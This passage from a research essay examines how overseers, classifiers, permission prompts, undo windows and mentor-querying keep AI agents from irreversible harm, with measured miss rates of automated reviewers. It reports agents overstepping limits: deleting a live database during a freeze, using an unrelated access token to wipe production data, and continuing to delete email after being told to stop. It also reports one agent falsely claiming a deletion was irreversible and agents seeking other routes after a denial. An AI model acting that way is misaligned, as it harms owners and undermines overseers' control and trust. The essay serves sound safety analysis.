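Switching off the learning helped, but removing the randomness while the agent was still learning did not, so forgetting was the main cause. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 30 percent.

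So the classifier has to keep blocking actions while the agent is still learning. Blocking prevents the first harm, and the penalty makes the agent propose harmful actions less often, but in this experiment the penalty never made blocking unnecessary. The risk is lower if the agent stops learning before it is deployed. Such an agent made no harmful attempts if it also stopped choosing actions at random, and one in about 330 episodes if it didn't.

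### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula for how long a person has to keep watching before the classifier can take over:

*C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N*

Here *t* is the time the overseer needs to judge one observation, *ρ* is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and *N* is the number of attempted catastrophes the classifier needs as examples. In Pong, each judgment took 0.8 seconds, one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and the classifier needed 120 examples. That comes to 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

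The total is this low only because the agent attempted catastrophes often. Once it had learned to stay away from the bottom of the screen, its attempts fell to about one in 100,000 observations. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples for the classifier would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour working days. Even at 0.1 seconds per observation, which Saunders and colleagues give as the human minimum, it would have taken about two weeks of continuous watching.

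The more careful an agent is, the fewer examples it supplies of the actions the classifier has to block. This is a problem even within a single training run, because the penalties make the agent careful before the classifier has seen enough examples. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. When the overseer blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and for many episodes never went under the other two. The researchers estimated that they would have had to watch for 70 hours to collect examples of it shooting the other barriers. They avoided this by starting some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

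Human oversight can take much longer in a larger world. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room that has a ledge to fall off. The researchers estimate that a person would need at least a year to oversee that many frames.

They suggest using agents that look for catastrophes early in training, possibly after practising in a simulator. That would lower *ρ* and save time, but it would also demand more of the overseer. Suppose the classifier needs 120 examples of the agent trying to break something, and the overseer misses 1 percent of attempts. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70 percent. A successful attempt is harmless in Pong. In a house, the owner would want the agent to practise on something other than the heirloom, and the classifier would then have to generalise from the practice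 objects to the heirloom.

In small environments, Abel and colleagues avoid the need to generalise by storing each blocked action in a table. The overseer can leave once the agent has attempted every catastrophic action. In the house described earlier, where four of 10,000 state-action pairs would break the heirloom, the overseer has to wait until the robot has tried all four. Until the robot tries the fourth, it poses no danger, but the overseer doesn't know whether it is safe to leave.

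### *Parenting*

Much of the overseer's time goes to reviewing actions in situations they have already dealt with. *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) saves some of this time by having the agent ask for approval mainly in unfamiliar surroundings. When it asks, the agent stops, draws two possible actions from its policy and asks its human "parent" which is better. The parent can also answer "either" or "neither", and "neither" makes the agent draw again.

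The chance that the agent asks is *p*ᶠ, where *f* is the number of times it has already asked in surroundings of that kind, so it always asks the first time. After four questions, the chance is about 6 percent if *p* is 0.5 and 96 percent if *p* is 0.99.

In familiar surroundings, the agent mostly acts without asking and records short clips of its behaviour. It later shows the parent two clips that start from the same state, one of its normal behaviour and one of an alternative, and asks which the parent prefers. Because the parent judges these clips only after the agent has acted, the agent has to ask about dangerous actions beforehand.

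One experiment shows how much the timing matters. The agent has to cross a small grid to a goal without falling into the water. Frye and Feige trained it from scratch 1,000 times by each of four methods, until it had learned the best route:

| Method | Average falls | Questions before acting | Questions about clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | None | None |
| Clips only | 47 | None | 51 |
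| Both, with *p* = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Both, with *p* = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

In Frye and Feige's experiment, the agent fell into the water 47 times when its supervisor, called the parent, answered 51 questions about clips of its behavior. It fell in less than once on average when the parent instead answered 49 questions before the agent acted. However, the parent was a program that always answered correctly and knew where the water was. Frye and Feige limit their method to dangers that people already understand.

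They also used a grid version of the broken vase, in which a box stands in the agent's way. The quickest route to the goal pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't get it out. A longer route moves the box in a way the agent can reverse. An agent rewarded for speed alone takes the quick route. A parent who cares about the box will never prefer that behaviour, so an agent that learns to do what its parent prefers has no reason to adopt it.

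Frye and Feige generated 50 more grids that the agent could solve only by moving a box, to test whether it was learning something general or just memorising a path. They taught it in 0, 20 or 40 of these grids, then counted the questions it needed in the remaining ten. It needed fewer questions when it had already learned in more grids. A manufacturer could likewise do most of the teaching before delivery and leave the customer to answer the questions particular to their home.

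Frye and Feige train the agent directly on the parent's preferences, without first converting them into a reward, because even if the parent answers perfectly, the agent can infer a reward that fits the answers but leads to the side effect. In the box example, suppose the reward is +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for an irreversible side effect and 0 for everything else. The quick route, which pushes the box into the corner, takes five moves and earns 1 − 1 = 0. The safe route takes seven moves and earns 1, so the agent chooses it. If we subtract 1 for every move, the quick route earns −5 and the safe route −6, so the agent chooses the quick one. Both rewards fit the parent's answers equally well, because the parent compares clips of the same length and the subtraction lowers both clips' rewards by the same amount.

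### What the overseer has to notice in time

Approval before execution works only if the overseer can keep up with the agent. The robot that MacGlashan and colleagues tested made a decision every 33 milliseconds. At 0.8 seconds per judgment, an overseer would need 24 seconds to approve one second of the robot's behaviour. Saunders and colleagues could slow down Atari games, but an overseer can't slow down traffic or a falling vase. Even where slowing down is possible, as it often is with software, the agent may then learn too slowly to be practical.

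The overseer must also say no early enough. The Atari trial used only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment, so the overseers didn't need to be good at the games. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames before the ball gets past the paddle. In an example from Abel and colleagues, a slow car can brake just before it hits something, but the overseer of a fast car has to recognise the danger well before the crash. If a robot carries a heavy box up a narrow staircase with a vase at the top, the owner may have to object at the bottom step, before anything looks wrong.

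An overseer won't block an action because of an effect they can't foresee, however much time they have. Abel and colleagues consider an overseer whose estimate of every action's long-run value is within β of the truth, and who allows an action only if its estimated value is within 2β of the highest estimate in that state. They prove that the best action is always allowed and that no allowed action is more than 4β worse than the best one. The best action is allowed because the overseer underrates it by at most β and overrates any other action by at most β. An allowed action can be 4β worse because the margin permits a gap of 2β between the estimates, and errors in the two estimates can add another 2β.

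If β is $5, the worst mistake the guarantee permits costs $20, so the overseer will certainly stop the agent from smashing a $1,000 heirloom. But β has to cover the overseer's largest error about any action. The owner who approved the cleaner that dulls the glaze overrated polishing by the full value of the damage. If the damage was $1,000, β is at least $1,000, and the guarantee permits mistakes costing up to $4,000. The guarantee is therefore strong when all of the overseer's errors are small, but one unsuspected danger can make it nearly worthless even if the overseer is right about everything else.

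### Permission prompts in software agents

Every day, many programmers now approve an agent's actions before they run. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write software and run commands on the user's computer. In their manual modes, they ask for approval before actions that could do damage. Both companies have published figures on how users respond to these prompts.

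Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of proposed actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent by August 2026. These rates don't by themselves show that users are careless, because a perfect overseer would also approve 97 percent of proposals if 97 percent were harmless.

A better test of human approval is whether people refuse dangerous actions. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

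The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was introducing an automatic reviewer to replace the prompts. But even if real users were three times as vigilant, they would still approve more than half of such commands, which leaves very little protection against irreversible harm.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports better results from people without a software background. In a simulated day, 113 participants supervised an agent that tried 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action individually. Another group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The published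 numbers imply that the first group blocked about 60 percent of the excessive actions and the second about 40 percent.

The rules did worse mainly because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them during the day. For 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, the agent had asked first, as it should, and a participant had explicitly approved the action.

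Participants in this study may have been more alert than programmers because bad proposals were so common. In ordinary use they are rare, so a careful agent gives a human overseer little practice at spotting them, just as it gives a classifier few examples to learn from. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area where the agent may act freely. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user in manual mode. An automatic reviewer refused seven of them, so if its judgments were right, a person would have had to read about a hundred harmless requests for every one worth refusing.

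Some users respond by switching the prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and that 43 percent of users of the command-line version had made rules that allow any command run through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python. A user who makes such a rule to allow one harmless script also allows every other script in that language. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may only reflect habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work.

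Some users who stop approving each action supervise the agent by interrupting it instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. This is probably sensible for most programming work, because correcting an occasional mistake is quicker than approving every step. But an interruption comes after the agent has started, so these users are again relying on feedback that arrives too late to prevent irreversible harm.

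Many prompts also omit information the overseer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and file systems and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports having both problems. The prompts show a command but not its effects on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it approves everything in the script. The user is in the same position as the owner who approved the cleaner, except that here a better prompt could have revealed the effect.

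Telling an agent to ask first is also less reliable than a mechanism that makes it wait for approval. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. In the scheme that Saunders and colleagues tested, the agent can't act without approval because its actions reach the environment only through the overseer.

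### Replacing the human approver

Ordinary products now use a classifier in place of the overseer, as proposed in 2017. In August 2026, Anthropic made its automatic reviewer the default for several Claude Code plans. This classifier is a language model that follows written rules about dangerous actions and takes the user's request into account. Unlike the classifier in the Atari trial, it doesn't learn from 4.5 hours of one overseer's decisions. It can therefore be used immediately, without first collecting 120 attempted disasters, but it has less information about what a particular user minds that most people don't.

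The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the tester study and did no worse as sessions got longer. Real cases are harder. When Anthropic tried an earlier version on 52 actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, it missed 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite its history. OpenAI's reviewer did about as well on artificial cases of the same kind, stopping 90.3 percent.

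These results favour the automatic reviewer over a tired human, but not over an attentive one. Anthropic says that switching to it is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to systems in use. A miss rate of 10 to 17 percent is also far too high for the only safeguard on an irreplaceable file.

It may be better to ask people fewer and better questions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a user may just prefer another approach, but they suggest that people read plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for approval of a whole plan, and others that let the user edit an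 action before approving it. Editing lets the user substitute something safe without stopping the work, as the Atari overseers could. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts also show whether the user could recover from the action, which would help people focus on the few requests where a wrong answer is permanent.

A refusal may still not teach the agent what the user objected to. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents look for another way to reach their goal after a user denies permission. This helps if the user objected only to the particular command, but not if they objected to its effect. If an owner refuses to let the robot push the box over the rug, it may drag the box over the rug instead. Saunders and colleagues suggested in 2017 that overseers could block an action and also explain why it is catastrophic, although each judgment would then take longer.

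## Undoing an action once it has been judged

Somebody may still be able to reverse an agent's action after an overseer disapproves of it. With this remedy, feedback still comes after the act, but premise 3, that nobody can undo the effect, is false. The agent still causes a first harm of each kind, but the owner pays for a repair rather than the whole loss.

The main advantage of undoing an action after judging it is that the overseer doesn't have to check every action in advance. This suits software better than households, because a computer can copy a database but not a household object such as an heirloom vase.

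### Three ways to undo an action

A *snapshot* is a copy of the state before an action. For example, a program can copy a file before the agent edits it, then restore the copy if the owner objects. The program has to make the copy before anyone knows whether they will need it.

*Delayed commitment* postpones the moment when an action becomes irreversible. An email program can hold a message for a minute before sending it, and a storage service can keep deleted data for two days before erasing it. This resembles requiring approval before execution, except that the action goes ahead if nobody responds.

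A *compensating action* makes up for an earlier action. The idea is familiar from 1980s database theory, where a *saga* is a long transaction split into steps, each with its own compensating step. Suppose an agent books a flight and then a hotel for a conference, and the organisers cancel the conference. The agent cancels the hotel and then the flight, and its owner pays any cancellation fees.

### Degrees of reversibility

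These methods don't all restore the same amount. Two of the 2026 papers on software agents sort actions by how completely somebody can undo them:

| Degree | What recovery achieves | Example | Waghmare and Sufi | *Revisable by Design* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | There is nothing to undo | Reading a file | R0 | Idempotent |
| Exact restoration | The earlier state returns | Editing a private file after saving a copy | R1 | Reversible |
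| Compensation | An acceptable substitute, at a known cost | Refunding a mistaken charge, or correcting an email that gave the wrong meeting time | R2 | Compensable |
| Difficult recovery | The earlier state may return, but only with outside help or open-ended effort | Locking the owner out of an account, so that the provider's staff have to restore access | R3 | No separate class |
| No recovery | Nothing brings the earlier state back or makes up for its loss | Publishing a secret, or deleting the only copy of a file | R4 | Irreversible |

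Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every deleted customer meets the first condition, but the person or agent responsible may still lack permission to restore the customers.

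The two papers disagree about email. *Revisable by Design* treats a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible. Both seem right for different emails, depending on whether the harm comes from misinforming the recipient or from revealing something true. A correction repairs most of the damage from a wrong meeting time, but it doesn't help if the email contained everyone's salaries.

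### How much of a task an agent can take back

*Revisable by Design* considers a user who changes their mind or notices a mistake while an agent is partway through a task. If an earlier action conflicts with the new instruction and is reversible, undoing it usually takes few resources. Compensating for an action always takes some. If the action is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instruction. A better model or planner can't change this once the agent has acted, but better tools can, such as a booking service that adds a way to cancel.

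The paper measures this with a *reversibility ratio*:

ρ = (tools that change nothing or whose effects are exactly reversible) / (all tools available for the task)

Suppose an agent planning a party has eight tools. Three only read information, three make changes it can exactly reverse, one books a room with a cancellation fee, and one makes a final payment. The first six have no unavoidable cost, so the agent's ratio ρ is 6/8, or 0.75. According to the paper, a run of *n* steps will contain on average at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions with unavoidable costs, or three in a run of 12 steps.

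That estimate holds only if the agent uses each of its tools about equally often, and most agents probably read far more often than they pay. The ratio also gives a $5 payment the same weight as a $50,000 one, so it is a better measure of how often an agent will be unable to undo an action than of how much the owner could lose.

When the user objects, the paper's method finds the earliest conflicting action that the agent can't exactly reverse, goes back to just before it, and plans again. If the party moves from Friday to Saturday, the agent cancels the Friday room and keeps the guest list it wrote earlier. In 1,008 runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools, this gave results about as good as starting over, which wasted 14.6 times as many completed steps.

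### Classifying tools in advance

Waghmare and Sufi use a program that assigns each action a class before it runs, based on a list of tools and written rules about their inputs. If an action has several effects, the least recoverable one determines its class. Anything the program doesn't recognise counts as irreversible. An owner can lower the class of a file edit by arranging a snapshot, but the program must confirm that the snapshot exists before the edit runs. If the snapshot fails, the original class applies.

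One list covers 536 tools that connect agents to services such as databases and web browsers. Of these, 333 change nothing. The list labels 115 of the other 203 (57 percent) as irreversible and only 31 as exactly restorable.

Even the count of 31 may be too high. Sufi later reviewed a sample of 150 tools that included all 31, mostly by approving an AI system's suggested ratings. He kept only one of the 31 as restorable and moved the other 30 to less recoverable classes. Across the whole sample, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the list, 67 were less favourable and six were more favourable. One reviewer working from AI suggestions can't settle which ratings are correct, but the disagreement suggests that people easily overestimate what an undo command restores because they forget to ask who has already seen the change or who has permission to reverse it.

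### Testing the undo commands

Waghmare and Sufi also ran some of these recoveries, and many worked. A saved copy restored a privately edited file exactly. Deleting a newly created database table usually returned the database to its earlier state, although one kind of table left a small empty internal table behind. In Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, the documented command undid an ordinary commit (a saved set of changes).

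Most of the exceptions appeared when somebody had done more work before the undo. In one test, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the snapshot removed both edits in all four versions of the test. A *three-way merge*, which compares the snapshot, the agent's version and the current version, removed only the agent's edit. When both changes were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

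The same thing happened with a database, where the agent created a table, somebody added a row to it, and the undo command deleted both. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that only compared before and after would have passed. In Git, if a colleague had saved a commit after the agent's, a command meant to remove the latest commit removed the colleague's from the branch and kept the agent's.

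Some recoveries failed even though nobody had done anything in the meantime. Undoing a Git commit that completed a merge restored the files but lost the markers that recorded the merge in progress. When the researchers closed a browser tab with an unsaved draft and reopened it, Chromium and Firefox brought back text from a plain text box, but Safari returned an empty box. All three browsers lost a draft written in an editor with formatting.

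Waghmare and Sufi picked these cases to probe particular weaknesses, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often undo fails in ordinary use. But they show that an action's name is not enough to determine whether it can be undone. For example, closing a tab may be harmless in one browser and destroy an hour's writing in another.

Research on agents has produced few measurements of this kind. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions in *Always-On Agents*. Only 27 described any way of rolling back decisions, and none reported how often an agent recovered after its stored information was corrupted, or what resources recovery took. The count includes work on restoring an agent's own memory, backing out of a half-finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Reversing outside effects matters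 most for side effects, and Ding and colleagues say work on it is rarer still. They don't claim to have covered the whole field, but they searched specifically for work on rollback, so they are unlikely to have missed most of it.

### Asking for approval only when undo would fail

If the owner can undo most mistakes, an agent could ask for approval only before actions that are hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi tested a similar rule, in which the agent asks before any action that needs a compensating action, would be hard to recover from, or is irreversible. Once the agent has read data, it also treats any action that could send information out as irreversible, unless the owner has listed the destination as safe.

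They applied the rule to recordings of 2,158 runs by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In some of these, an attacker had hidden instructions in material the agent read. The researchers could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular action:

| Rule | Harmful actions it would have stopped to ask about | Approvals requested in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before severe actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
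| Ask before anything that changes something | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Ask according to reversibility, with the check on outgoing information | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The reversibility rule covered 11 more of the 29 harmful actions than the simple rule about changes, and required only nine more approvals. It covered those 11 because the researchers did not count fetching a web page as ordinary reading, since the address an agent requests can carry private data to whoever runs the site. When they did count it as ordinary reading, both rules covered 18 actions.

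The result is disappointing if the aim was to spare the overseer, because the rule still required about 1.6 approvals per ordinary run. Taking snapshots only reduced the total from 1,904 to 1,903, because just one file edit in the ordinary runs met the conditions for a private copy. The recordings also don't show whether a person would have refused the 29 harmful actions, and the tests of permission prompts give little reason to expect that they would.

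### Finding the way back before acting

In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a program works out how to reverse an action before the agent takes it. An expert first writes down which tools can undo or compensate for which others. When the agent proposes an action, the program searches these rules for a sequence of steps that would reverse it. The sequence can then go to whoever has to approve the action.

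Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. For a step that exactly reverses something, the score is the expert's confidence in that step. A compensating step scores less, depending on how much it would leave unrepaired. With a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, it scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. The whole sequence takes the score of its weakest step, so a single irreversible step brings the sequence's score to 0. In the main experiment, the program blocked any action that scored below 0.80.

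This gives an approver something concrete to check. "Change this booking; to reverse it, change it back and pay $40" is a better question than "Change this booking?" But the experiment didn't test how people respond to such information, because the program blocked actions by itself. It also never carried out the recovery sequences, and the tests by Waghmare and Sufi are a good reason to try them.

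Kang and colleagues tested the program with six language models on simulated customer service tasks for airlines, retail and telecom. It raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models did worse on retail tasks, where the program often blocked returns and exchanges, many of which the customer may have wanted.

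The airline gains may not come from reasoning about recovery. In a separate comparison, Kang and colleagues let the program accept only exact inverses. The airline rules contained none, so the program refused nearly every change. This raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. A program that refused every change might have done as well. The score measures whether the agent completed its task correctly, and nobody counted the harms that blocking prevented.

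### The SaaStr database

Two well-known accidents show what undoing an action involves when the data belongs to a real business. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. According to Fortune (2025), a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to the live system was in force. Lemkin had also told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it.

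The agent deleted data from the live database anyway. Dhaka Stream reports that the lost records covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and acknowledged that the agent had made changes during a freeze, so Lemkin isn't the only source for those facts.

The reason for the deletion is much less certain. When Lemkin questioned the agent, its answers included claims that it had "panicked" and had made a "catastrophic failure of judgment", and news reports widely repeated these phrases. But a language model can produce a plausible account of an earlier action without reliable access to what caused it, and there is no other evidence that the agent panicked.

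The agent wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could reverse the deletion. The Stack reports that he seemed to believe this, although Replit's own guide said that its rollback feature covered database changes. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin eventually tried the rollback and got his data back. If he had kept believing the agent, he might have lost the data for good. An owner should find out how to restore their data before an accident, and from someone other than the agent.

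Masad offered Lemkin a refund. SFist (2025) reports that he also announced better rollback and separate databases for development and live use. The separation matters more, because a mistake made during development then affects data that nobody depends on.

### The PocketOS database

Jer Crane founded PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, he describes what happened on April 24, 2026. He was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a *staging environment*, a copy of the system for testing. The agent had trouble with a login credential, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

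One of the agent's rules prohibited destructive or irreversible Git commands unless the user asked for them. Crane says the rule matches both Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. Read literally, it didn't cover deleting a storage volume, which isn't a Git command, but nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

The command deleted the live database in nine seconds. It also deleted the regular backups, which were stored in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old, and he restored it. On Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

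Railway later recovered the missing data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in direct contact. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable, but the company keeps additional "disaster backups" at another site. Neither he nor Cooper specifies which copies Railway used.

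Crane and Railway agree about the token and the command. When asked why it had run the command, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane calls this a confession. The explanation fits the events, but the model produced it afterwards in response to a question, so it can't show what led to the command.

Railway already had a safeguard that could have prevented this accident. Anyone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to change their mind. But when an agent or other program deleted a volume through the API, the deletion took effect at once and was close to irreversible. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too.

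By Waghmare and Sufi's standard, this was a difficult recovery rather than an exact restoration, because Crane couldn't restore the data himself. He waited about two days for someone who could, and the repair then took half an hour. He had also assumed that his regular backups would survive anything that happened to the database, but a snapshot protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent can't delete the snapshot.

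### The undo window

An undo window is useful only if it is longer than the overseer's delay. That delay has several parts:

time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out the undo < length of the window

Suppose a small firm has a 48-hour recovery window like Railway's, and an employee checks the database at 9 a.m. every working day and immediately restores it if it is missing. If an agent deletes the database at 5 p.m. on a Tuesday, the employee restores it 16 hours later. If the agent deletes it at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the window closes at 5 p.m. on Sunday, and the data can no longer be recovered when the employee arrives on Monday.

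The firm is unprotected against anything the agent deletes between 9 a.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Saturday. If a deletion is equally likely at any hour, one in seven will fall in that period. A window slightly longer than 72 hours would cover every normal weekend, but a public holiday on Monday would require more than 96.

These calculations assume that somebody notices the damage. A missing database is obvious, but if an agent changes one digit in an old invoice, the error may go unnoticed until the annual audit. By then, every undo window has closed and the firm may have overwritten its backups.

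A longer window also means that the firm has to store the data for longer and customers who want it erased have to wait. Some actions are useless if delayed, such as an email about tonight's dinner that is held until Monday so that someone can object. If the owner needs the effect before the overseer can react, delayed commitment doesn't help, and somebody has to approve the action beforehand.

### What a restoration leaves behind

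Even a perfect restoration doesn't undo the harm done while the data was missing. Suppose the firm extends its window to 80 hours, so the employee can restore the database on Monday after the Friday deletion. If the firm is open for eight hours on each weekend day and loses $50 an hour without its records, it has still lost $800. Similarly, PocketOS's customers got their bookings back on Sunday, but they had already dealt with Saturday's drivers without them. A delay can prevent this kind of loss if the system keeps the data in use until the window closes, but not if it hides the data immediately.

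Work done in response to an accident can also make the accident harder to undo. By Sunday, the rental firms had spent a day working from a three-month-old copy of the database and adding reconstructed bookings to it. Writing Friday's database over that copy would have erased their additions. The longer the owner waits to restore the data, the more of this work there is to merge.

Disclosing information is even harder to undo. If an agent sends a patient's medical record to the wrong address, deleting the message may remove the recipient's copy but not their knowledge of the contents. Snapshots don't help, and an apology compensates for very little. Delayed commitment can help, but only because the message hasn't been sent yet, so there is nothing to undo. That is why Waghmare and Sufi don't allow an owner to lower the class of a disclosure by arranging a backup.

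Restoring a system can also erase what the agent learned from the mistake. According to the guide that The Stack quotes, Replit's rollback returned the agent's conversation to the earlier point along with the database. If the owner's complaint existed only in that conversation, the restored agent would have no record of it and could repeat the mistake. *Revisable by Design* avoids this by adding the user's objection to the task before the agent restarts from the earlier point. A box-pushing robot needs the same precaution if its owner cleans the rug and then resets the robot to a backup from before its first trip, because the reset returns its penalty for the rug to zero.

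## Deciding when to ask for help if mistakes cannot be repaired

An owner cannot replace a broken heirloom, but few owners want to approve a robot's every move to protect one. The robot could instead act alone in familiar situations and ask for help in unfamiliar ones. If it always asks in time, premise 4 is false, because the robot never takes a harmful action before somebody has judged a similar one.

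The agent asks a *mentor*, who responds by showing the action they would take. The agent needs less of the mentor's time when each answer applies to more situations. In the worst case, the agent has to keep asking in a fixed share of situations forever. If the mentor's behaviour follows a simple enough pattern, the agent can ask less and less often and still be almost as safe as the mentor.

### A product of chances

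In the model Plaut and colleagues use, an agent faces *T* situations one after another. In each round it either asks the mentor or chooses an action itself. Let μₜ(*x*, *a*) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round *t* if the agent takes action *a* in situation *x*. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is the product of these probabilities.

Because the factors for each round are multiplied together, small risks compound quickly, as they did for the *Road Runner* agent. A good round also can't make up for a bad one, since no factor is greater than 1.

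The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its *regret* is the amount by which its overall chance falls short of the mentor's:

*R* = E[∏ μₜ(*x*ₜ, π(*x*ₜ)) − ∏ μₜ(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ)]

Here π(*x*) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, ∏ is the product over all rounds, and E is the average over anything random. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 0.99 and the agent does so with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04.

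An agent can avoid all regret by always asking, but it should also limit how much of the mentor's time it takes up. Regret should approach 0 as *T* grows, and the number of questions should be *sublinear*, which means that the share of rounds in which the agent asks also approaches 0. For example, an agent that asks √*T* questions asks in 1 percent of 10,000 rounds but only 0.1 percent of a million.

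Regret can shrink in a longer run, even though every extra round adds risk, because the agent knows *T* in advance and chooses how cautious to be accordingly. An agent with a million rounds ahead of it is more careful from the first round than an agent with a thousand.

The model also relies on local generalization, the assumption that using the mentor's answer from a similar situation adds a risk of at most *L* times the distance between the two situations.

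### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Even with local generalization, for any agent that asks a sublinear number of questions, there are environments in which the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe but the agent's chance of avoiding it approaches zero as *T* grows.

The proof builds such an environment. Each situation is a random point on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into *f* equal sections, and the agent has two actions. In each section, a coin toss decides which action is perfectly safe. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section and becomes steadily more dangerous towards the middle, where its risk is *L*/(2*f*). Because both actions are safe at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next without a sudden jump in risk. An answer in one section therefore gives the agent no information about the others.

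Suppose there are 1,000 sections and a million rounds, *L* is 1, and the agent guesses. It will be wrong about 500,000 times. A wrong action has a risk of 1/2,000 in the middle of a section and 1/4,000 on average, so the risks add up to about 500,000/4,000 = 125. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about *e*⁻¹²⁵, or less than one in 10⁵⁴.

If the agent knew where the sections were, it could solve this problem with 1,000 well-placed questions. The theorem also applies to that agent, because there can be more sections than questions. But the number of sections can't be too large, because smaller sections make each mistake less dangerous. With a million sections, an agent that was wrong in all of a million rounds would still have at least a 61 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. The most harmful number of sections is therefore between the number of questions and the number of rounds.

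An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds has about a 2 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe if there are 32,000 sections. If it asks 10,000 questions in 100 million rounds and there are a million sections, its chance is about four in a million. In the second case, the agent asks ten times as many questions but in a smaller share of its rounds, and it is much less safe.

### Where the mentor's answers follow a pattern

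Real tasks are usually more regular than this. Suppose a robot carries vases and only their weight matters, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The mentor lifts vases below a certain weight with one hand and heavier ones with two. The robot doesn't know that threshold, but a simple algorithm lets it work safely.

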